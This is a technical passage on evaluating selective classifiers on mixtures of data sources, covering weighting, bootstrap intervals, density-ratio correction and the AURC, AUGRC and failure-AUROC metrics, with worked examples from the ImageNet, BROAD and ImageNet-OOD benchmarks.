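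To avoid this, Gogulapati and *Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking* (2025) average over all random orders of the tied inputs. Suppose the classifier has already given b answers, of which a are wrong, and a tied block contains m inputs, with e wrong answers among them. If it answers j of these inputs at random, its expected selective risk is

(a + j · e/m) / (b + j).

The weighted version replaces the counts with sums of weights, and j/m with the probability of answering each tied input. It gives the expected weight of the wrong answers divided by the expected weight of all answers. These values are useful for drawing a complete curve, but a deployed system with a fixed threshold answers either all the tied inputs or none of them, so it can only reach the points at the ends of blocks.

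### Effective sample size

Weights reduce precision when a few inputs have to represent a large part of the mixture. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

n_eff = 1 / Σₖ (πₖ² / nₖ).

The effective sample size, n_eff, is the number of independent, equally weighted inputs that would estimate an average with the same variance. If a single input has variance v in every source, the average over the nₖ inputs from source k has variance v / nₖ, and multiplying that average by πₖ multiplies its variance by πₖ². The weighted sum therefore has variance v · Σₖ (πₖ² / nₖ), which equals v / n_eff.

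The ImageNet test of Liang and colleagues has 50,000 ordinary, 950,000 corrupted and 17,256 new-class images. If each source had a weight of one third and all the images were independent, the effective sample size would be about 114,000. The small number of new-class images is the main limit. Doubling it would raise the effective size to about 180,000, while doubling the number of corrupted images would raise it only to about 115,000.

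Selective risk depends mainly on the inputs that the classifier answers, and their effective size is C² / Σₖ (πₖ² cₖ / nₖ). If the classifier answered 90% of the ordinary images, 75% of the corrupted ones and 10% of the new-class ones, this effective size would be about 125,000. That would be larger than the effective size of the whole test, even though the classifier would answer only 58% of the mixture, because it would leave most of the heavily weighted new-class images unanswered.

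Liu and colleagues found evidence for the same point in synthetic experiments with weights that compensate for covariate shift. They measured how many labelled examples their method needed to guarantee both a maximum risk and a minimum coverage. In one family of problems, this number had a rank correlation of 0.936 with a measure of how uneven the weights were among the accepted inputs, and a correlation of only 0.026 with the effective size of the whole sample. They have not proved that the accepted inputs determine the difficulty in general, and they describe the effective-sample-size interpretation as heuristic.

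Neither effective size is enough to compute a standard error, because the variance can differ between sources. At full coverage, for instance, every answer to a new-class input is wrong, so the new-class source adds no sampling error to the selective risk, no matter how few images it has.

### Keeping copies of an image together

The figure of 114,000 is also too high, because the test contains each ordinary photograph in 20 versions. If the classifier gave the same result on every version of a photograph, the test would effectively have 50,000 photographs with two thirds of the weight and 17,256 new-class images with one third, for an effective sample size of about 65,000. The right figure is probably between 65,000 and 114,000.

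The mistake can be more serious when dataset sizes determine the weights. Treating all 1,017,256 images as independent could then make a confidence interval less than a quarter as wide as it should be.

The bootstrap can account for these copies. It draws inputs at random from the test set, with replacement, until it has a new set of the same size, and then recomputes the result. The spread of results over many repetitions gives a confidence interval. The basic version draws each image separately and so treats copies as independent. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), which tests language models on several altered versions of each example, warns that ignoring the dependence between versions makes the intervals too narrow. Its bootstrap draws the original examples and keeps all versions of each.

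*SPARC* (2026), a paper on matching images with text, does the same with images, which bring along all their captions and corrupted versions. It draws 5,000 samples and recomputes the complete statistic each time. For the ImageNet mixture, one round would go as follows:

1. Draw 50,000 photographs with replacement. Each brings its ordinary version and all 19 corrupted ones, as many times as it appears in the draw.
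2. Draw 17,256 new-class images separately.
3. Keep the mixture weights πₖ fixed, recompute πₖ / nₖ, sort the inputs again and draw the whole curve.

After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results at a given coverage form the interval. To compare two confidence scores, the evaluator should apply both to the same draws and take the difference each time, so that variation affecting both scores equally cancels out.

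Medical images need the same care even when none of them are artificial copies. *Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* (2026) samples patients instead of images, because images of the same patient share anatomy, pathology and how the machine took them. By the same reasoning, a claim about unfamiliar hospitals in general needs test images from several of them, because even a thousand patients from one new hospital give little information about how much hospitals differ.

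These intervals account only for sampling variation. If the evaluator has chosen the wrong weights, a larger test set will narrow the interval without correcting the error those weights introduce.

### When the new inputs have no labels

A hospital that has just installed a new scanner may have thousands of images from it but no confirmed diagnoses. It can measure coverage immediately, because coverage depends only on the scores. To estimate the selective risk, it can use older labelled images and give more weight to those that resemble the new ones.

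Let p(x) be the density of the labelled inputs and q(x) that of the new ones. The density ratio is ρ(x) = q(x) / p(x). A ratio of 3 means that images like x are three times as common among the new inputs. With g and ℓ as before, the selective risk on the new inputs is

R = E_p[ρ ℓ g] / E_p[ρ g],

where E_p is the average over the labelled distribution. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) traces this kind of weighting to a paper by Shimodaira from 2000. The denominator is the coverage on the new inputs, so an evaluator can also measure it directly on them. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) combines the two kinds of data in this way, with weighted errors from the labelled inputs and a count of accepted inputs from the unlabelled ones.

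Suppose 800 of 1,000 labelled images are sharp and 200 are blurred, while 40% of the new images are sharp and 60% blurred. The ratio is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 for sharp images and 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 for blurred ones. The classifier answers 720 of the sharp images with 36 errors, and 100 of the blurred ones with 20 errors. Its selective risk on the labelled images is 56 / 820 = 6.8%. On the new images, the estimate is

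(0.5 × 36 + 3 × 20) / (0.5 × 720 + 3 × 100) = 78 / 660 = 11.8%.

This is the same mixture formula, with sharp and blurred images as the two sources. With real images, the ratio varies continuously and is usually unknown, but a second classifier trained to tell new images from old ones can estimate it. If that classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and gives an image a 75% probability of being new, the estimated ratio is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3.

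The method assumes pure covariate shift, meaning that images that look the same have the same probability of each diagnosis in both groups. Ulichney and Coston (2026) note in *Beyond the Training Distribution* that this assumption cannot be tested directly with the available data, since the new inputs have no labels. The assumption would fail if the new hospital used different criteria to separate two diseases.

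Ulichney and Coston also address missing labels, since hospitals often learn the true outcome only for patients who had further tests. Their correction gives more weight to labelled patients who were unlikely to get a label, and it requires every kind of patient to have some chance of getting one. A selective classifier can break this condition. If doctors diagnose only the images on which it abstains, the images it classifies have no labels, and no weighting can recover its selective risk. The hospital would also have to check a random sample of the images it classifies.

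The labelled inputs must also cover the region where the new inputs lie. Suppose only one of the 1,000 labelled images is blurred, but 60% of the new ones are. That image has a ratio of 600, and the effective sample size falls below three. If the classifier answers it, the estimate depends almost entirely on whether that one answer is right. If no labelled images are blurred, the ratio is infinite for the new blurred images, and the labelled data contain no information about errors on them. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) gives this instability as a reason to avoid density ratios when adjusting confidence scores.

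*Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) discusses one of two partial remedies, raising the ratios to a power, which can reduce their variance but makes the correction incomplete. In the example with 200 blurred images, taking square roots raises the effective sample size from 500 to about 830 but lowers the estimated risk from 11.8% to 8.8%. This may be a good compromise for training a model, but it is hard to defend for evaluation, because 8.8% is not the risk on either the old images or the new ones.

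The other remedy, in *KMM-CP* (2026), is to restrict the correction to the region where the two groups overlap. This suits selective classification fairly well. If the classifier abstains on every input outside the overlap, its coverage will be lower, but we can still estimate its selective risk from the labelled inputs.

Neither remedy helps with a new disease that looks like a known one. The density ratio may be moderate and the overlap good, but the old labels still give the wrong error rate. A small labelled sample is more reliable here because it requires no assumption about how the new images differ from the old ones. If the true selective risk is 12%, checking 200 randomly chosen answers on images from the new scanner would estimate it to within about 4.5 percentage points.

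## Summarising the curve in one number

Risk-coverage curves often cross, so researchers who compare many confidence scores usually reduce each curve to a single number. How the scores compare then depends on which part of the curve that number weights most. In the two-source example, where every input from B has a higher confidence score than every input from A, the score is better than random abstention under one common summary and worse under another.

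| Summary | The score | Ideal order | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| AURC | 0.251 | 0.050 | 0.300 |
| AURC up to 25% coverage | 0 | 0 | 0.300 |
| AURC up to 50% coverage | 0.153 | 0 | 0.300 |
| Normalised AURC | 0.80 | 0 | 1 |
| AUGRC | 0.1575 | 0.045 | 0.150 |
| Selective risk at 50% coverage | 50% | 0% | 30% |
| Selective risk at 90% coverage | 27.8% | 22.2% | 30% |
| Coverage at 5% risk | 26.3% | 73.7% | 0% |

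The ideal order puts all correct answers before all incorrect ones. With a random order, the selective risk stays at the overall error rate of 30% at every coverage level.

### The area under the curve

AURC is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage:

AURC = ∫₀¹ R(c) dc.

If a user were equally likely to choose any coverage, AURC would be the expected error rate among the answers. In the example, the risk at coverage c is zero up to 25%, (c − 0.25) / c from 25% to 50%, 0.25 / c from 50% to 95%, and (c − 0.70) / c from 95% to 100%. The areas under these four pieces are 0, 0.077, 0.160 and 0.014, which add up to an AURC of 0.251.

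On a finite test set, Gogulapati averages the selective risks after the first input, the first two, and so on. In a weighted test, each risk counts in proportion to the weight of the input just added. For the ten images of the disease classifier, the unweighted average also happens to be 0.251. With the hospital's expected weights of 80%, 15% and 5%, the average falls to 0.134. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024) showed in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* that the usual estimators are biased in general but approach the true value as the test set grows, so estimates from small test sets need some caution.

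Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC as the main measure because it depends on both the classifier's accuracy and the order of its scores. Li and colleagues extend it to systems with two scores and two thresholds. AURC does not distinguish minor errors from serious ones. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have identical risk-coverage curves even though one makes more serious errors, so no summary of the curve can separate them.

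### Stopping at a chosen coverage

The right half of the curve doesn't matter to a user who will never let the classifier answer more than half of the inputs. Liang and colleagues therefore also compute the area up to a coverage α and divide it by α, which gives the average risk over that range. In the two-source example, this average is zero for α = 0.25, the same as for the ideal order. For α = 0.5 it is 0.153, which is the AURC of source B alone, because the classifier answers only inputs from B in that range.

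Papers need to state the coverage range they use to compute AURC. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), which reproduces an earlier study of language models, could not determine which range that study had used. The earlier study reported an AURC of 0.311 for both a yes-or-no flag and a finer score that also ordered the cases the flag left tied. Equal values would make sense if the area stopped at 73.7% coverage, because both scores put the same 221 of 300 cases first. But the earlier study also reported an ideal AURC of 0.068, which would be about 0.01 if the area stopped there. The reproduction therefore had to compute its own results with and without the 73.7% cutoff.

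### Normalised AURC

An AURC of 0.251 is hard to judge without knowing how low it could have been. Cattelan and Silva's normalised AURC, from *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023), places it on a scale from the ideal order to a random one:

normalised AURC = (AURC − ideal AURC) / (error rate − ideal AURC).

The error rate appears in the denominator because it equals the AURC of a random order. In the example, the result is (0.251 − 0.050) / (0.300 − 0.050) = 0.80, so ranking by this score gives only a fifth of the possible improvement over random abstention. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules from mass spectra, uses the same scale under the name "relative AURC".

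If the classifier and the weights are fixed, normalising cannot change which of two scores is better, since it subtracts the same number from both AURCs and divides both by the same number. Normalising matters when the classifier or the test changes. Heng and Soh tested the largest softmax value as a score for CLIP, a model that matches images to text. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the AURC was 0.091 and the normalised AURC 0.54. When they added corrupted photographs, the AURC rose to 0.151 but the normalised AURC fell to 0.33. The model made more mistakes on the mixture, but its scores ranked its predictions closer to the best possible order.

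Normalised AURC cannot safely be treated as a measure of ranking alone. When Cattelan and Silva examined it under distribution shift, ranking quality appeared to fall, but they could explain this by the classifiers' lower accuracy.

### AUGRC and the weight of confident errors

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, proposed a different area. They replace selective risk with the share of all inputs that the classifier answers wrongly, which they call generalized risk:

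G(c) = c · R(c), AUGRC = ∫₀¹ G(c) dc.

In the two-source example, G is zero up to 25% coverage, climbs to 0.25 at 50%, stays there until 95%, and ends at 0.30. The area under the curve is 0.03125 + 0.1125 + 0.01375 = 0.1575. A random order would give an area of half the error rate, 0.150, so by this measure abstaining according to the score is slightly worse than abstaining at random.

AUGRC also has a simple interpretation. Draw two inputs at random: AUGRC is the probability that the classifier is wrong on the first and that the first has the higher score. Traub and colleagues derive from this kind of comparison that, with accuracy a,

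AUGRC = (1 − failure AUROC) · a(1 − a) + (1 − a)² / 2.

The second term is the AUGRC of the ideal order, here 0.3² / 2 = 0.045. The failure AUROC in the example is 0.464, below the 0.5 of a random order, so the score places wrong answers above right ones more often than not.

AURC and AUGRC disagree because they weight the same error differently, depending on its place in the order in which the classifier answers inputs. Zhou and colleagues' formula implies that an error on the input answered when coverage reaches u has a weight of −ln u in AURC. In AUGRC the weight is 1 − u.

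| Coverage at which the error enters | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Average over all positions | 1 | 0.5 |

The classifier's errors on B make up 25% of all inputs and enter between 25% and 50% coverage. Their average weight in AURC is 1.00, the same as for errors in random positions. Its errors on A, another 5% of inputs, enter last and have almost no weight. AURC is therefore 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.251, which is better than random. In AUGRC, the errors on B have an average weight of 0.625, a quarter more than in random positions. This outweighs the good placement of the errors on A, so AUGRC is worse than random.

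The AURC is favourable because the classifier makes no mistakes on the first quarter of the inputs, which carries 60% of the total weight in AURC, compared with 44% in AUGRC.

Traub and colleagues consider AURC's weighting a flaw. They argue that selective risk is the right figure for one person whose case the classifier has already answered at a fixed threshold, but that a benchmark covering all thresholds should measure the share of all incoming cases that end in undetected errors. They also want a measure to improve whenever accuracy or failure AUROC improves and the other stays the same. AUGRC satisfies this condition, but AURC does not. In one of their constructed examples with 20 predictions, the system with lower accuracy and lower failure AUROC gets the better AURC.

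They found the same thing on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A classifier trained with an option to abstain had higher accuracy and a better failure AUROC than one that averages its predictions over random changes to the network, but the second had the better AURC. The cause was a handful of the first classifier's 446 errors, four of which came within the first 27% of coverage. The images behind these confident errors were ambiguous or mislabelled. In a test of 10,000 images, an error on the most confident prediction counts nearly ten times as much as an average error in AURC and twice as much in AUGRC, so a few bad labels can decide a comparison.

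In their main experiment, which had no shift, Traub and colleagues ranked 13 scores by each measure on six datasets, using 500 bootstrap samples of each test set. The top three differed between the two measures on five of the six datasets. Under shift, the effect of changing the measure varies. In their results for a house-number classifier tested with CIFAR-10 photographs as new classes, all 13 scores have the same order under both measures.

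The paper's co-authors include Jaeger, Lüth and Bungert, who had recommended AURC two years earlier. Later papers that use AUGRC as their primary measure include *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) and *Does Image Disagreement Help Decide Which Breast Ultrasound Predictions to Defer?* (2026). *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) compared its method with a simpler baseline and reached the same conclusion under both measures. That is weak evidence against Traub and colleagues, since two methods are less likely to swap ranks than 13 similar ones.

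AUGRC also has a limitation. When the classifier and weights are fixed, accuracy is constant, so by the formula above AUGRC ranks confidence scores in the same order as failure AUROC. Agreement between the two rankings is therefore not additional evidence that one score is better than another.

AURC's heavy weight on early errors is also sometimes appropriate. Suppose new-class inputs make up 1% of a mixture and receive the highest scores. They alone add 0.056 to AURC, compared with 0.010 if they were ranked at random, and 0.010 to AUGRC, compared with 0.005. A user who answers only 5% of inputs would find at least one answer in five wrong, which justifies the large increase in AURC, though a user who answers 80% would hardly notice these errors. Traub and colleagues' case for AUGRC is convincing for a general benchmark, where nobody knows the coverage, and they suggest a partial AUGRC for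 applications where some coverages are irrelevant. For a classifier that will answer only at very high confidence, AUGRC over the full range could obscure the errors that matter most.

### Reading off one point

Risk at a fixed coverage is the easiest summary to explain to a user, and it suits a hospital that knows how many images its doctors can review. Gogulapati reports this risk at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% coverage. For the two-source example, the risks are 50%, 35.7%, 31.3% and 27.8% respectively. Someone who saw only these four figures would conclude that the classifier does worst when it is most selective, although it makes no errors below 25% coverage.

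A rule can also have the better area but do worse at a particular coverage. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) notes that this can happen when a rule is best at coverages of 50% to 70% but inferior at 80%, and reports one experiment where it did.

A classifier's accuracy limits what any confidence score can achieve, as it did for the question-answering model of Kamath and colleagues. If the classifier is right on a share p of inputs and answers a share c, its selective accuracy cannot exceed p / c. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses this limit as a first check on language models that diagnose rare diseases. Eight small models named the right disease first in at most 4.6% of ultra-rare cases, so at 10% coverage none could be right on more than 46% of its answers, even with a perfect confidence score. On a mixture, the check should use the accuracy on each source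 as well as the pooled accuracy, because the pooled figure can be high even when the target is impossible on one source.

Coverage at a fixed risk is the share of inputs a classifier can answer while keeping its error rate within a limit. Sournac and colleagues use it to show how badly classifiers cope with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that alter images slightly to cause errors. At 5% risk, three existing methods could answer only 26%, 23% and 18% of the attacked images.

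This summary is unstable when the curve rises and falls. In the two-source example, the highest coverage with a risk of at most 26% is 34%. Raising the limit to 27% increases that coverage to 96%, because the curve dips to 26.3% near its right-hand end. An evaluator who stops where the curve first crosses the limit gets 34% in both cases. Evaluators should report which rule they use, and readers can check the curve to see whether the choice affects the result.

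### Why an average over sources is not enough

Many papers compute a summary for each source and then average the results. In the example, the score orders the inputs within each source perfectly, so A has an AURC of 0.005 and B has an AURC of 0.153. Their average is 0.079, but the AURC of the mixture is 0.251.

The mixture's AURC can also be lower than the average. If every input from A scored higher than every input from B, with the order within each source unchanged, it would be 0.071. Averaging the AURCs, like averaging risk-coverage curves, assumes equal coverage on each source. Answering the easier source first gives a slightly lower AURC than that average, while answering the harder one first gives a much higher one.

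Sournac and colleagues average AUGRC over clean and attacked images in this way. For their own method with basic data augmentation, the values are 0.022 and 0.107, and the average is 0.0645. These values and the corresponding accuracies, 88.2% and 55.4%, can be used to calculate AUGRC for an equal mixture in two cases. It would be 0.062 if every clean image outscored every attacked one, and 0.144 if the reverse were true. The average is a reasonable measure of whether a method copes with both conditions, but it doesn't show how the method performs when attacked images arrive among clean ones.

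An average also depends on which datasets go into it. Heng and Soh compare their best combination for EVA, with an average AURC of 0.0386, to their best one for CLIP, at 0.0501. According to their tables, the EVA figure averages four datasets and the CLIP figure averages seven. On the same four datasets, CLIP's average is 0.0643, so EVA's lead more than doubles, from 0.0115 to 0.0257.

Albzour and Lam (2026) report both kinds of figure in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*. They divided 917 cell images into five parts and trained a model five times, testing it on a different part each time. They did this for a single network and for an ensemble that averages two networks.

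| | Average of the five AURCs | AURC of the pooled predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.0045 | 0.0072 |
| Ensemble | 0.0022 | 0.0020 |

The ensemble reduces AURC by about half when AURC is averaged over the five runs, and by 72% when it is computed on the pooled predictions. Albzour and Lam explain that each run rescaled its confidence scores with its own constant, so pooling mixes scores that are not quite comparable. They base their statistical claims on the averages, which is right for cross-validation because no hospital would run five models and rank their scores together. For a mixture of sources, the pooled figure is the right one because any mismatch between the sources' scores is part of the classifier's performance.

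### What to report

No single number is enough for a mixture, but a fairly short set of results is:

- The mixture weights and the reason for choosing them. Without them, nobody can interpret or reproduce any of the other figures.
- The whole risk-coverage curve for the mixture, with AURC or AUGRC beside it and the values for the ideal and random orders. It should be clear whether the area covers the full range.
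- The selective risk at a low coverage, such as 10% or 20%, with the number of errors behind it. This shows whether the most confident answers are reliable, and the number of errors shows whether a few doubtful labels could have produced the result.
- The share of each source that the classifier answers, and the error rate among those answers, at every threshold the paper discusses. The breast ultrasound study reports a similar breakdown by diagnosis, along with the number of malignant cases that the system keeps and calls benign.
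- The same results under other plausible weights.

The last item can change the conclusion. The table uses the same scores as the two-source example and changes only the share of inputs from A.

| Share of A | AURC | Random order | AUGRC | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.251 | 0.300 | 0.158 | 0.150 |
| 90% | 0.135 | 0.140 | 0.050 | 0.070 |

When the sources supply equal shares of the inputs, the score beats random abstention on AURC but loses to it on AUGRC. When A supplies 90% of the inputs, the score barely beats random abstention on AURC but clearly beats it on AUGRC. The errors on B are now accepted between 5% and 10% coverage, where each one adds a lot to AURC, but there are far fewer of them.

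Comparisons between two scores can change in the same way. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) examines when two scores keep the same order throughout a range of possible mixes, and distinguishes this from having a good AUROC overall or in every group. For a fixed classifier, the answer also applies to AUGRC, because AUROC and AUGRC put the scores in the same order at any given mix. An evaluator who is unsure whether unknown diseases will make up 1% or 10% of the images should therefore compare the scores at both ends of that range and at several points in between.

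## Why a score that works on each source can fail on the mixture

In the two-source example, the failure AUROC is 1 on source A, 1 on source B and 0.46 on an equal mixture. The classifier and its scores are the same in all three tests, but the AUROC on the mixture also includes comparisons between right answers on one source and wrong answers on the other. The score ranks most of these pairs in the wrong order.

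### Splitting the failure AUROC by pairs of sources

Failure AUROC compares a random right answer with a random wrong one. In a mixture, each of the two can come from any source. Let αᵢ be the share of all right answers that come from source i, and βⱼ the share of all wrong answers that come from source j. If source k has mixture weight πₖ and the classifier is right on a share aₖ of its inputs, then

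αᵢ = πᵢ aᵢ / Σₖ πₖ aₖ, βⱼ = πⱼ (1 − aⱼ) / Σₖ πₖ (1 − aₖ).

Let Fᵢⱼ be the probability that a random right answer from source i has a higher score than a random wrong answer from source j, with ties counting half. The failure AUROC on the mixture is then

Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ βⱼ Fᵢⱼ.

A test on one source measures only the terms with i = j. In the two-source example these cover 34 of every 84 pairs.

| Right answer from | Wrong answer from | Share of pairs | F when B scores above A | F when A scores above B |
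|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 9/84 | 1 | 1 |
| A | B | 45/84 | 0 | 1 |
| B | A | 5/84 | 1 | 0 |
| B | B | 25/84 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixture | | | 39/84 = 0.46 | 79/84 = 0.94 |

Most of the right answers come from A and most of the wrong ones from B, so more than half of the pairs consist of a right answer on A and a wrong answer on B. How the score ranks inputs from A relative to those from B therefore matters more here than how it ranks inputs within each source. With more sources, testing each one separately covers an even smaller share of the pairs. For ten sources of equal size and equal accuracy, it covers a tenth.

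*The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) proved this decomposition for groups of people. One of its examples uses COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, and a score that should be higher for people who do not reoffend. The score had a similar AUROC within each group, 0.737 for Black defendants and 0.701 for white defendants. But a Black defendant who did not reoffend outscored a white defendant who committed another violent offence only 60.4% of the time, while a white defendant who did not reoffend outscored a Black defendant who committed another violent offence 81.3% of the time. Someone who compared only the within-group figures would have concluded that the score served Black defendants slightly better.

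The values Fᵢⱼ do not depend on the mixture weights, so an evaluator can measure them once and recompute the sum for any mixture. At fixed accuracy, AUGRC is a linear function of failure AUROC, so the same values also determine AUGRC. AURC cannot be broken down into pairs in this way.

### Where the wrong order comes from

A shift can move all of a source's scores up or down. Suppose that on each source the scores of wrong answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the scores of right answers follow the same distribution 2 units higher. The failure AUROC is then 0.92 on each source, however far the shift moves its scores. The next table keeps the accuracies and weights of the two-source example and moves all of B's scores by the same amount.

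| Move of B's scores | Right on A against wrong on B | Right on B against wrong on A | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 up | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| 2 up | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| none | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 1 down | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| 2 down | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 4 down | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.91 |

Raising the scores of the harder source, B, greatly reduces the pooled AUROC, while lowering them slightly improves it. Lowering them by 4 units barely reduces AUROC, even though the classifier then answers hardly any inputs from B until it has answered nearly all of those from A, including the ones it gets wrong. The classifier makes few errors on A, so pairs that rank an error on A above a correct answer on B are a small share of the total. A classifier can therefore have a good pooled AUROC while rejecting nearly every input from one source.

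Scores can also differ in scale between sources. Suppose the gap between the two largest logits is typically 4 for right answers on ordinary images and 1.5 for wrong ones. If another source produces logits three times as large, its gaps are 12 and 4.5, and its wrong answers outscore the right answers on ordinary images. Albzour and Lam's pooled cross-validation results had a mild form of this problem. Evaluators can accidentally hide it by rescaling the scores from each source separately. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (Ghinassi, La and Ong, 2026) rescales each method's scores to the range from 0 to 1 separately on each part of its benchmark. This doesn't affect the average AUROC it reports, because the AUROC on each part stays the same. In a test on a mixture, the same step would use source labels that a deployed classifier does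 not have, and it could remove the mismatch that the test should reveal.

A score can fail on the mixture if its distribution is the same on every source but the error rate is not. Suppose half of the inputs from each source get a high score and half a low one. On A, the classifier is right on 98% of the high-scoring inputs and 82% of the low-scoring ones. On B, the figures are 60% and 40%. High-scoring inputs are more accurate than low-scoring ones on both sources, and the failure AUROC is 0.72 on A and 0.60 on B. At 50% coverage, the classifier answers the high-scoring half of each source, and the selective risk is 21%. Answering all of A and none of B would reduce the risk to 10%, because the classifier is more accurate on low-scoring inputs from A than on high-scoring inputs from B. The failure AUROC on the mixture is 0.61, but it would be 0.79 if every input from A outscored every input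 from B.

Some scores measure how strange an input is, not how likely the classifier is to get it wrong. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this difference. The best possible score for OOD detection is an input's density among foreign inputs divided by its density among familiar ones, which doesn't depend on the classifier's answer. Such a score ranks a blurred image that the classifier gets right as riskier than an ordinary image that it gets wrong, and it does this more reliably the better it detects blur.

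Even without any shift, how unusual an input is can predict errors less well than the classifier's confidence does. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, Gogulapati measured how far an image's internal features lie from the centre of the predicted class. On ordinary test images, this distance had a failure AUROC of 0.822, compared with 0.923 for the largest softmax value. The experiment used one network and a deliberately simple distance, so it does not show that distance scores are worse in general.

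The last cause is new-class inputs with confident scores. Testing each source separately cannot reveal this problem, because a source of new classes has no right answers and therefore no failure AUROC of its own. It affects the mixture only through its wrong answers, which must score below right answers from other sources. If 10% of inputs belong to new classes and the classifier is right on 90% of the rest, new classes supply 10 of every 19 wrong answers, and so more than half of the pairs of right and wrong answers that determine the mixture's AUROC.

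### BROAD: the same scores under five shifts

*Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) introduced the BROAD benchmark to test whether detectors can handle more than new classes. Its ordinary images are ImageNet photographs. Its shifted images show new classes, contain small alterations designed to fool a network, come from image generators, are heavily corrupted (for example, by blur or snow), or show two known classes side by side.

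They plotted the distributions of three scores: the largest softmax value, ViM and a Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training data. All three separated ImageNet from iNaturalist, a standard source of new classes. On the other shifts, the distributions overlapped to very different degrees. The scores' AUROC values for a vision transformer, a common type of image model, show this unevenness. A value below 0.5 means the score usually treats the shifted images as more familiar than ordinary ones.

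| What the score has to detect | Largest softmax value | ViM | Mahalanobis distance, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on ordinary images | 0.892 | 0.757 | 0.549 |
| Errors on corrupted images | 0.958 | 0.916 | 0.991 |
| All corrupted images | 0.786 | 0.798 | 0.956 |
| New classes | 0.906 | 0.958 | 0.892 |
| Images with two known classes | 0.719 | 0.685 | 0.261 |

The Mahalanobis distance averaged over all layers detects corruption almost perfectly but is barely better than chance at detecting errors on ordinary photographs. It also scores images containing two known classes as more familiar than ordinary photographs about three times in four. If any single answer to such an image counts as an error, as it does for Guille-Escuret and colleagues, a classifier using this score tends to accept those errors before it accepts ordinary photographs.

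The second row needs care because, for corrupted images, the BROAD test of error detection compares wrong answers on corrupted images with right answers on ordinary ones. This is a single Fᵢⱼ. It leaves out right answers on corrupted images, so a detector that rejected every corrupted image would score 1. Guille-Escuret and colleagues found that methods which detect shifts well also do well on this test, and inferred that there may be no need to trade off shift detection against error detection. The test's design makes that agreement likely, so it is weak evidence about a mixture.

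The third row illustrates what the test leaves out. Suppose the network classifies half of the corrupted images correctly. For the Mahalanobis distance to reach 0.956 on all the corrupted images, the correctly classified ones must score below a random ordinary image at least 91% of the time. Since this distance hardly separates right answers from wrong ones on ordinary images, the correctly classified corrupted images probably score below misclassified ordinary images almost as often.

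### ImageNet-OOD: detectors that react to style

Most collections of new-class images also differ from the training data in style, so a detector can succeed on them by detecting the difference in style. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built *ImageNet-OOD* to separate the effect of new classes from the effect of style. They took 31,807 images of 637 new classes from the same larger collection as ImageNet's own thousand classes, which kept the style nearly the same. They removed broader and narrower versions of the known classes, such as "frozen dessert" when "ice cream" is known, and checked the remaining classes by hand for pairs that look alike, such as violins and violas.

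They then tested nine scores on 13 networks. The table gives the average AUROC for five of them. The first two columns measure how well each score distinguishes new classes from known ones, whether or not the network classifies the known ones correctly. The last two measure how well it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, counting every answer on a new class as wrong.

| Score | New classes among ordinary photographs | New classes among sketches of known classes | Errors, photographs and new classes | Errors, sketches and new classes |
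|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax value | 0.798 | 0.464 | 0.869 | 0.768 |
| Largest logit | 0.805 | 0.410 | 0.841 | 0.726 |
| Energy | 0.799 | 0.399 | 0.831 | 0.709 |
| ViM | 0.798 | 0.318 | 0.825 | 0.647 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.593 | 0.263 | 0.550 | 0.472 |

All five scores tend to rank a sketch of a known object as stranger than a photograph of an unknown one. The second column alone does not show that this harms selective prediction, because the networks misclassify some sketches and should reject those. The last column accounts for this by counting the rejection of a misclassified sketch as correct, and the scores most sensitive to sketches still do worst. With the nearest-neighbour score, a wrong answer gets a higher score than a right one more than half the time.

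Yang and colleagues also zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich. The network still recognised it, though its confidence fell from about 100% to 98%. Before the zoom, the photograph ranked above more than 99% of the new-class images under each of the four scores they tried. Afterwards, it ranked above 95.3% of them by largest softmax value, but only 61.6% by ViM.

In another check, they computed the scores on five networks with random weights. These networks had learned nothing, so no image should have scored as more familiar than another. Yet blurred images scored as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar, while the scores detected new classes at close to chance level. The scores therefore partly detect pixel properties unrelated to what a network has learned. This also makes it hard to predict whether a shift will raise or lower a score.

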